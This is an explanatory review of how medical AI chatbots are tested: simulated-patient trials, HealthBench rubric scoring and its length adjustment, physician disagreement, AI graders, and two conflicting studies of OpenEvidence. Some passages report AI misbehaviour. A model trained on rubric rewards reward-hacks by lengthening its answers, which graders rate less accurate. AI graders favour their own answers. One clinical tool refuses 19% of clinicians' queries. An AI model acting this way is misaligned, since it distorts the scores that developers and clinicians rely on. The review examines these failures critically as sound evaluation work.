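Bean's simulated patient had no persona to make it vague or forgetful. A better simulator might leave out the facts that real people leave out. But tests such as MedPI grade what the system says, so they would count a correct suggestion as a success even if the patient ignored it. More than half of the loss in the trial came after the system had made a correct suggestion. A tester could ask the simulated patient for a final decision, but would first need evidence that simulated patients decide as people do.

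The trial's 1,800 chatbot conversations are public, so they can be used for such a check. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has already used some of them to rate how chatbots communicate. The designer of a new simulator could run the same ten scenarios and compare the results with the trial's conversations, looking at which facts appear in the first message and how often the final answer includes a condition the model suggested.

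*MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations, cites the trial as a reason to run interactive tests before expensive studies with people. This is a reasonable way to reject poor systems early, but a system that passes may still fail to help its users.

### Role-playing, old models and inexperienced users

Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about an invented case than about their own health. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts without looking it up in a text, and has more at stake than a participant paid £2.25. But a frightened patient may explain things badly, so it's unclear whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants. The control group was role-playing too, so role-playing can't easily explain why chatbot users did worse, unless it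 makes conversation harder than searching. That is possible, since a chatbot may ask about sensations that the participant never had.

The models were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. According to The Star, OpenAI replied that it had retired the model in the study and that, by its own data, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should reduce the loss from missing facts, but they won't necessarily help people choose among the model's suggestions. The researchers leave open whether stronger models will help users more or just widen the gap.

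People may also get better at using chatbots. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% of cases for those without one. This shows that a person can gain a great deal from a model, but not that practice alone would bring an untrained person to that level, because medical students already know which symptoms to report and can judge a list of diseases. At least 1,102 of Bean's participants completed two scenarios, and comparing their first and second attempts would give an early indication of whether they were learning.

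### Newer studies and real patients

Breda and colleagues studied 13,917 Fitbit users between June 2025 and April 2026. Each user described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked a series of questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. For users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five.

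The versions that led the interview were 27.57% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Two of them asked standard medical questions and together reached 77.5% accuracy, while the two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%. This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover many of the facts that users leave out. But the study scored the chatbot's list rather than the user's decision, and it had no group without AI. Fewer than one in ten users reported a diagnosis, and those who saw a clinician may have had clearer or more serious symptoms.

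Two smaller reports also involve real patients. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study at one hospital with no comparison group. Supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Xi (2026), in 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using an AI symptom checker. That result is more encouraging than Bean's about where to seek care, but a symptom checker that guides the user through an assessment is a different product from an open-ended chatbot.

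None of these studies compares a current model alone, people using it and people without it on the same cases, so they can't show whether the gap remains. A Chinese trial has a design much closer to Bean's. According to a registry entry on Syfrah (2025), it aimed to enrol 6,360 adults, finished in July 2025 and used 48 vignettes instead of ten. Participants first answered without help, which gave each of them a baseline, then consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also tested DeepSeek alone and 33 physicians on the same vignettes.

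However, one of its rules could favour the chatbot. The trial excluded search engine users who finished in under 180 seconds and DeepSeek users who finished in under 360 seconds. If people who hurry make more mistakes, the higher limit would remove more of the weak answers from the DeepSeek group. Reporting the results with and without these exclusions would show how much the rule affects them.

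## Scoring written answers: length, rubrics and AI graders

Bean and colleagues could mark their participants' answers by checking whether each named at least one condition on a list. A chatbot's full reply is harder to mark because one paragraph can give sound advice, leave out a warning and add something false. Testers usually score such replies with a rubric, and because physicians can't read thousands of replies, an AI grader decides which criteria each one meets. The score depends partly on the reply's length, which criteria the rubric includes, and which model does the grading.

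### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes it as a set of 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. Language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

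Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer should not do. The score is

score = points earned / positive points available

Here is an invented rubric for the woman with the swollen calf. The short answer is the one from the first section: "This could be a clot in a deep vein. Get seen today. If you become breathless, call an ambulance."

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | With two more facts | With two more facts and a massage tip |
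|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an assessment today | +8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Names a possible clot in a deep vein | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Says to call an ambulance if she becomes breathless | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that the pill and the flight raise her risk | +4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Says that an ultrasound scan can confirm a clot | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests massaging the calf | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Score | | 19/25 = 76% | 25/25 = 100% | 17/25 = 68% |

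Leaving out the massage tip earns no points, because only positive points count in the denominator. Some researchers use a different formula that also gives credit for every penalty avoided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) scored one small model's HealthBench answers both ways and got 21.2% with OpenAI's formula and 47.4% with the other. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which formula was used.

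An answer can also score below zero. One that only suggested a massage would get −8/25, or −32%. OpenAI's procedure keeps negative scores when averaging but replaces the average with zero if it is negative, so two models listed at zero may have very different underlying averages. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes an openly documented way of training medical models, lists the small model Apertus-8B at 0.0 on HealthBench Hard because its average was negative.

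### Why longer answers score higher

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort HealthBench's criteria by what they reward. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or advice to see a professional, carried 76.1% of the weight. Criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 22.5%. A physician can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way it could be wrong or irrelevant. Each extra sentence can therefore earn points, usually with little risk of losing them. For example, an answer would lose no points under the rubric above for adding a paragraph on compression socks for the woman's next flight.

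Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, ran an experiment on how answer length affects scores. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 items in Chinese. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria and linked every medical claim in them to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook, so a reader can check why an answer gained or lost a point. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 items. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519. Scores rose with length in both models, by an average of 5.8 percentage points per 1,000 characters.

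That rate doesn't apply to English, because 1,000 Chinese characters hold far more information than 1,000 English letters. It also combines the effect of length with the effect of content. A model asked for detail adds medical content as well as words, and some of that content may be useful.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. Within a single question, longer answers got higher scores from all six AI graders, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But when the study compared two families of models, the one whose answers were 2.3 times as long scored no higher (0.868 compared with 0.875). The study concludes that scores depend on which criteria an answer covers, not on its length. This is good evidence that padding alone does little to raise scores, but weaker evidence that length doesn't help, because the family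 with longer answers might have scored even lower if its answers had been as short as the other's.

The most direct remedy is to compare systems at the same answer length. A tester can ask every system for a concise, a default and a detailed answer, then plot each system's score against length.

### Training a model on a rubric

The effect grows when developers use rubric scores as the reward in training. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, rewarding it for each criterion that an AI grader marked as met. The model's score on HealthBench, which they had kept out of the training, rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, and its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

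Nearly all the improvement came from adding content. The model met 49.3% of the criteria that reward including something, up from 40.6%. On criteria about errors and unwanted content, it stayed at about 71%.

The researchers also had three leading models compare the answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In 718 cases, both comparisons produced a majority verdict. The graders preferred the trained model in 68% of these cases when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model in 57% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, and much less concise.

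Mahmoud and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure. Their comparison slightly favours that conclusion, because they told the graders working without a rubric to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short accurate answer. Physicians reading the same pairs without those instructions would judge them more fairly. Even so, the drop in rated accuracy is a warning that a higher rubric score can accompany worse medical advice.

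A developer who trains on rubrics should therefore include criteria for false and irrelevant statements, and have physicians who haven't seen the rubric compare a sample of answers from before and after training. A tester who sees a jump in a model's HealthBench score should check whether the model's answers have also become longer.

### The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks drawn from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. It builds a correction for length into the score. Suppose that each additional character raises an answer's raw score by c on average. To estimate what the answer would have scored at 2,000 characters, subtract c for every character above 2,000 and add c for every character below it:

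adjusted = raw − c × (length − 2,000)

For scores from 0 to 1, OpenAI set c at 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, so 500 extra characters lower the score by 0.0147, or 1.47 points out of 100. It appears to have used much the same method as Zhao and colleagues, estimating c from the slope of score against length when models answer with different amounts of detail.

*InclusionMed* (2026), a set of health benchmarks, describes adjusting each answer's score, averaging the results, and only then limiting the average to the range from 0 to 100. Because the formula is linear, the average adjusted score equals the average raw score minus c times the average excess length. A reader can therefore work out a model's average answer length from its two scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4 before adjustment and 59.1 after it. Dividing the difference of 3.3 points, or 0.033, by c (2.94 × 10⁻⁵) gives an average excess of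 about 1,100 characters, so its answers averaged about 3,100 characters.

| Model | Raw score | Adjusted score | Implied average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 5,500 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | 3,100 characters |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.9 | 34.2 | 3,300 characters |

The adjustment reverses the order of the top two. These models answered without a separate reasoning step, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. For comparison, OpenAI reports scores of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for answers written by physicians.

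The formula uses 2,000 characters as a reference point, not a threshold, so shorter answers gain points. This treats systems consistently, but an empty reply that triggered no negative criterion would earn 2,000 × 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, or 5.9 points. On HealthBench Hard, where the published value of c is 7.84 × 10⁻⁵, it would earn 15.7 points. A tester could prevent this by giving the bonus only to answers that meet the most important criteria.

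For most answers, the length penalty does little to discourage extra text. A sentence of 100 characters lowers the score by about 0.3 points. In the swollen calf rubric, even a one-point criterion is worth 4 points out of 100, so adding a sentence raises the expected score if it has more than about a 7% chance of meeting such a criterion. A system can therefore still raise its score by adding many speculative sentences.

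The value of c can also decide whether a model appears to have improved. *MeditronFO* applied the HealthBench Professional value to the original HealthBench. Training had raised Apertus-70B's score by 10.0 points while its answers grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, and the adjustment reduced the gain to 4.6 points. The same value would reduce the gain of the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained from 9.6 points to about 5.6, and the larger value from HealthBench Hard would turn that gain into a loss of about 1.2. Neither adjustment would show that the graders had found the answers less accurate.

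A tester who borrows c from another benchmark is guessing at the size of the correction. Estimating c on the test in use and publishing the raw score, adjusted score and average length together is safer. Zhao and colleagues did this for ten models. The adjustment did not change the ranking on their cases built from real laboratory reports, but on their simpler scenarios it moved Kimi-K3 into second place, ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro.

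### Tuning answers to the formula

Developers who know the formula can tailor their systems' answers to it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a TietAI system in which several models divide up a clinical question and write a joint answer. One version averaged 4,383 characters per answer. For the next version, the developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut wordiness but never clinical content, and the average fell to 2,789.

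With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The answers were 1,594 characters shorter, which should have added about 4.7 points through the length adjustment alone. If both scores include that adjustment, as the paper indicates, the raw score must have fallen from about 68.7 to 65.0. The shorter answers met fewer criteria, but the length penalty shrank by more than the raw score fell.

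Cruz and Rey-Blanco say that the limit preserved the clinical content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. That count can't show whether an answer lost one warning out of six. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same two versions, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9. (A footnote in the paper reverses the direction of this change, but its tables agree that the score fell.) Comparing the criteria each version met would show what the system had cut, and a physician could then judge whether it mattered.

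The system's score also depended on how much of each conversation it saw. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user follows up on an earlier message, for example by asking for a table after a question about a diet. Some test software passes on only the last message, so the model has to make the table without knowing the topic. With the same main model, the system scored 50.6 when it saw only the last message and 58.5 when it saw the whole conversation. This difference is several times as large as the gain from shorter answers, so testers should state how much of the conversation the system saw.

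### When a longer answer is better

Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that penalizing every character also penalizes references, caveats and warnings specific to the patient. The objection is strongest for writing tasks, which make up 142 of the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional. A discharge letter for the woman with the swollen calf needs the scan result, the drug and dose, the warning signs and the follow-up date. The answer to a question about that dose may need one line, but the formula compares both texts with 2,000 characters.

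The effect of length may also not be linear. The first few sentences of an answer usually contain the most important advice, so lengthening an answer from 500 to 1,500 characters probably adds more than lengthening it from 4,500 to 5,500. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest having clinicians judge where extra text stops helping, and leaving references and appendices out of the character count.

Some of Med Evidence Bench's criteria required an answer to state the relevant guideline rule and name its source, although the prompt had asked only for an interpretation of the case. The ten models earned 16.5% of the available points for matching the evidence in this way and 36.6% of those for applying it to the patient. An answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not naming a guideline. Zhao and colleagues reasonably defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician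 check the advice, but the prompt should then ask for one.

Testers can deal with most of this by setting a separate reference length for each kind of task. Zhao and colleagues did so for their two kinds of open question. For a discharge letter, the reference could be the typical length of letters that physicians consider complete.

### How often physicians agree on a criterion

Even a good scoring formula depends on correct decisions about which criteria an answer meets. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians. In nearly all cases, two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

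Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would have produced agreement in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. Kappa is therefore about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the sources of variation in the physicians' decisions. Which physician made the decision explained 2.4% of the variation and which criterion was applied explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained at the level of the individual case. They treat this remainder as a measure of disagreement, but it also includes real differences between answers. Even if all physicians agreed, some answers would meet a criterion and others would not, and the statistical model would count that variation as unexplained. The kappa calculation suggests that disagreement over the same answer accounts for a little under two-thirds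 of the total variation.

The 2.4% means that strict and lenient physicians are not the main source of disagreement, so replacing the harshest graders would hardly help. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with only 13.4% where the medical evidence was unsettled and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. For example, suppose a criterion is "recommends urgent care" and the woman never mentions whether she is short of breath. One physician may assume that she isn't, and the other may want the answer to allow for both possibilities.

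When a case lacks a needed fact, testers should add it or state in the criterion what a good answer should do without it. This would not remove most of the disagreement, since missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Testers should also use more than two physicians on a sample and report contested criteria separately, so that readers can see how much of a model's lead depends on them. No physician was asked to judge the same answer twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

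### How well AI graders match physicians

OpenAI used macro F1, which here averages performance on met and unmet criteria, to compare its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader was therefore about as reliable as a single physician, who is not very reliable on these criteria.

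Zhao and colleagues report much closer agreement. Three physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged 1,296 criteria in answers to 159 laboratory cases. The AI grader scored 0.930 against their majority vote. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with a reference based on the other two. The figures are probably high because each criterion describes a single behaviour, which leaves less to interpret.

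All 159 answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results don't show whether the grader works equally well on other models' answers. The researchers did not test the grader on the simpler scenarios, which supply almost half of the benchmark's points. It did worst on the criteria that require the most judgment, scoring 0.848 on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The physicians did worst there too, at 0.801.

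A small difference between graders can become large when developers train a model against them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders with medical experts on about 3,200 decisions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.802. They then trained the same model with each grader. The share of newly credited criteria that three stronger graders unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini also reached its best HealthBench score less than halfway through training and then got worse.

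The graders typically erred by giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, by treating an implied point as stated, or by accepting a statement that was on the right topic but made a different point. In the swollen calf example, a grader might accept "watch for any new symptoms" as a warning about breathlessness.

Testers can make these mistakes less likely by splitting compound criteria and requiring the grader to quote the words that meet each one. They should also have physicians check a sample from every system, focusing on the criteria where a mistake could harm a patient. In the triage replication, a physician similarly audited the contested answers.

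### Graders that prefer their own answers

An AI grader may also favour answers it wrote itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, the researchers compared how different graders ranked the same answer:

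self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from its own model

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. Based on the published averages, it ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other graders ranked them at about 4.7.

Claude Opus 5's lower figure of 0.97 is not good evidence that it is a fairer grader than GPT-5.6 Sol. The other graders already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could have moved them up by only about one place, and it moved them nearly that far.

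Neither hiding the names nor removing the list of scoring criteria did much to reduce the preference. The main experiment already hid the names, and revealing them on 200 questions slightly reduced the preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the criteria left it at 1.26. The models were probably responding to features of the writing or to a shared idea of what a good answer contains. Length also affected the rankings. An answer twice as long as another placed about 1.3 positions higher, after allowing for who had written it.

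The researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations with a simulated patient. They cut each conversation off after two, four, six and eight messages and had the models rank every version. The preference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

These figures come from rankings and may not apply to a rubric such as HealthBench's, where the grader judges one answer at a time. When Ansari and colleagues looked at scores from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other graders did, yet it ranked them above 94% of its rivals. Its low scores may only reflect strict marking. The study's comparison with physicians is also incomplete, so it can't yet show whether the other seven graders are closer to clinical opinion than GPT-5.6 Terra is.

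The researchers recommend panels of graders from different companies. A panel dilutes a model's preference for its own answers but doesn't remove it if that model still votes on them. In the published rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Excluding each model's votes on its own answers changes these averages to about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead.

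A tester should therefore exclude every grader made by the same company as the system it is grading. When two companies' systems are close, both companies' models can grade both sets of answers. If each model scores its own company's answers higher, physicians should decide. This check requires both systems' answers, so Cruz and Rey-Blanco could not run it against ChatGPT for Clinicians, because OpenAI had published only overall scores for that system.

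## Opposite verdicts on specialist and general-purpose systems

OpenEvidence is an AI service that answers clinicians' questions by searching the medical literature and citing what it finds. In June 2026, a study in Nature Medicine concluded that general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave better answers than OpenEvidence. A second study soon concluded the reverse. Both studies used questions that clinicians had asked at work and hid the systems' names from the physicians who graded the answers. The studies differed in many other ways, and their data help to show which differences could have reversed the result.

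### Twelve physicians and a hospital's own questions

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) first compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general-purpose models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench items. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all outscored both tools. The journal version used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead. These models also outscored the tools on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on HealthBench.

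The journal's *Peer Review File* (the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies) describes a third part of the study, which the researchers added after the first round of review. They took 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a private version of GPT at NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the study originated. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a free comparison.

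The three general-purpose models scored highest, with Gemini averaging 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. Google's AI Overview averaged 3.27, and the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, averaged 3.24 and 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above both clinical tools, although they agreed poorly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20). UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while most of the other systems refused 1–3%.

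OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If its overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimensions, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so a good part of its deficit came from how it presented its answers.

The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged an answer as harmful, but 100 queries are too few to compare rare harms. In written comments on low-scoring answers, the physicians described a safety-critical omission 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general-purpose model. This difference is only a reason to investigate further, because comments were optional and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards.

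### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer called the original design circular because OpenAI had created HealthBench, its GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its GPT-5 scored highest. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general-purpose models under test, and AI graders tend to favour their own answers. The reviewer said that some circularity remained and that the physicians' scores should be the main evidence. The researchers agreed and now describe the HealthBench results as supplementary.

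The reviewers also suspected that the general-purpose models had seen the public benchmarks in training. The private NYU queries address this concern well, but because they are private, no one else can rerun the test.

Another objection was that the researchers used an API for the general-purpose models but typed the questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand. They replied that the clinical tools had no public API, which is fair. But the researchers also tested the systems months apart, putting the benchmark questions to OpenEvidence in September 2025, to UpToDate in November, and to the newer general-purpose models in February 2026. They queried all the systems in February for the NYU questions, so the difference in dates doesn't affect the physicians' scores.

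In the second round, the same reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The researchers declined, because doctors have to read a product's answers as they come, even if they are wordy or badly organised. They did drop their statistical tests of clinical tools as a group, since they had only two, but the paper's final title still makes a general claim about "Specialized Clinical AI Tools".

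### OpenEvidence's questions and 149 physicians

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. A language model lightly reworded them to protect privacy. The researchers left out follow-up questions and tasks such as translation, documentation and summarising, some of which might have suited a general-purpose chatbot better.

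The study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, compared answers from two of the four systems side by side, and judged which answer was better on five dimensions. All answers appeared in the same layout. The researchers randomly assigned 100 physicians to see only the text of the answers, and 49 to see the citations too.

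The main measure was

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 50% of its comparisons, loses 25% and ties the rest has a win difference of 25 points. These are the results for OpenEvidence against the other three systems:

| Dimension | Text only | Text with citations | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | +35.7 | +14.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +46.2 | +24.7 |
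| Source quality | +38.8 | +59.3 | +27.6 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +51.6 | +18.8 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +59.7 | +25.3 |

In the text-only comparison, Claude (−1.5) and Gemini (−2.1) had win differences near zero on accuracy, while GPT-5.5 came last at −21.1. A win difference measures how often physicians preferred a system, but not by how much. When the researchers counted only verdicts of "much better", OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

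The physicians often disagreed here too. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-point scale 74–77% of the time, compared with 52% if they had chosen at random. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the dimensions and was only 0.09 for verifiability.

Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians invited (1.2%) completed the survey. Doctors who choose to grade chatbots may not have typical views about what makes a good answer.

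### Who had a stake in the result

Feng and colleagues work at the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard, Stanford, the University of Washington and affiliated institutions. None of them is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, and emailed and paid the physicians. Feng ran the analysis according to a plan fixed in advance, without knowing which system was which. This guards against bias in the analysis, but not in the choice of questions and graders. The researchers published every question, answer and rating, so other physicians can grade the same material.

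*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of a conflict of interest and demanded a retraction and an apology. The company said that the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under journal and institutional rules.

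The motive OpenEvidence alleges does not explain why 12 physicians who could not see the systems' names all preferred the other answers. It could have influenced which queries the researchers chose, but outsiders cannot check that because the paper includes only sample questions. UpToDate made this complaint when it called the sample "non-reproducible".

### Which differences could reverse the ranking

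| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of clinicians' questions | A hospital's private GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version graded by physicians | Website, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |
| Physicians | 12, with no known matching to topics | 149, matched by specialty |
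| Rating | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Dimensions used in only one study | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Formatting | Each system's own | The same for every system |
| Citations | Quality not assessed | Hidden from 100 physicians, shown to 49 |
| Could a grader recognise a product? | Possibly, from its format or wording | Possibly, from its wording, and more easily from its citations |

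Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer general-purpose models don't explain the reversal. Gemini beat OpenEvidence by 0.38 points in the first study, but physicians in the second more often preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy to Gemini's.

The source of the questions probably matters, since each study took its questions from people who had chosen one kind of product. When Feng and colleagues tested this by adding 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence's lead shrank on all five dimensions but did not disappear. Vishwanath and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on the same benchmark, so the source of the questions cannot fully explain the studies' disagreement.

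When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models also generally ranked OpenEvidence first, differing from the physicians mainly over the order of the rest. The use of AI graders in the earlier HealthBench test therefore probably does not explain the opposite verdicts. Other possible causes are the HealthBench rubrics, the nine months between the two versions of OpenEvidence, and the move from its website to its API.

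Answer length explains some of the results. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. It may therefore have come last because its answers were short. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length does not account for its first place.

Recognition may have added to OpenEvidence's lead. About half of the physicians had an account with the company, and they favored it by 33.8 points on accuracy, compared with 22.6 points among the others. The researchers identified users by email address, so they counted anyone registered under a different address as a non-user. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since the physicians counted as non-users also preferred OpenEvidence, but some of them may have had accounts. The breakdowns by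 length and by account both include physicians who saw citations, so neither isolates the effect of the text.

The choice of dimensions could easily change an overall ranking. OpenEvidence's worst dimension in the first study was clarity, which the second study did not assess. The second did assess source quality and verifiability, where a product built around citations should do well. But the studies' results also differ on accuracy and completeness, which both assessed.

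Neither study tested whether matching graders by specialty or comparing answers in pairs changes the ranking. The public data make this easy to test. Physicians from other specialties could score the same OpenEvidence and Gemini answers one at a time, from 1 to 4. If Gemini moved ahead, the change would come from the grading method, because the questions and answers would be the same.

### Removing formatting and citations

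Suppose two systems both tell a doctor that a woman with a swollen calf needs an ultrasound scan today. One puts this in bold at the top and links to a guideline, while the other puts it in the fourth sentence of a paragraph. Removing the bold type and the link lets a grader compare the medical advice without being swayed by its appearance, and also makes the product harder to recognise.

But the doctor who uses the first system finds the advice sooner and can check it. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because of its layout and references, both of which a text-only test removes.

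His praise for the layout is hard to reconcile with OpenEvidence's low clarity score at NYU. Feng and colleagues chose the API partly because copying answers from a website can damage their formatting or cut them short. If that happened at NYU, the physicians may have marked OpenEvidence down for damage caused by copying. Comparing the texts they graded with the original screens would show whether copying had changed the answers.

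The text-only results also show a limit of the method. Physicians had to judge which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing any citations, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this criterion. Some answers named a guideline in the text, which would have helped. Otherwise, the physicians may have been rating their general impression of an answer's quality instead of its sources.

Showing the citations raised OpenEvidence's lead in verifiability from 26.2 to 59.7 points, a benefit that a text-only test misses. It also raised the lead in accuracy from 24.7 to 35.7, although citations don't change what an answer says. The published confidence intervals suggest that chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large. The citations may have made an answer look accurate or revealed which product had written it. This is more likely than physicians checking the sources and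 finding that OpenEvidence was right, because the median time for reading two answers and rating them on five dimensions was 127 seconds, too short for most to have checked much.

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and did not confirm any as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the claims, so the study only partly shows whether the citations deserve trust. Few doctors will check this themselves, because each response had about 33 references on average.

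A tester can keep both kinds of evidence by having one group of physicians grade the plain text first and a different group grade the complete product afterwards. The second group should also open a few randomly chosen citations and record whether each supports the sentence it follows.

### NOHARM and the harm of leaving something out

Both studies relied on graders to notice what an answer had left out. If neither answer mentions the scan and the physician grading them doesn't think of it, the two answers tie. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by listing the possible actions before any system answers.

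Their benchmark has 100 cases from ten specialties, based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as tests, drugs and referrals. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

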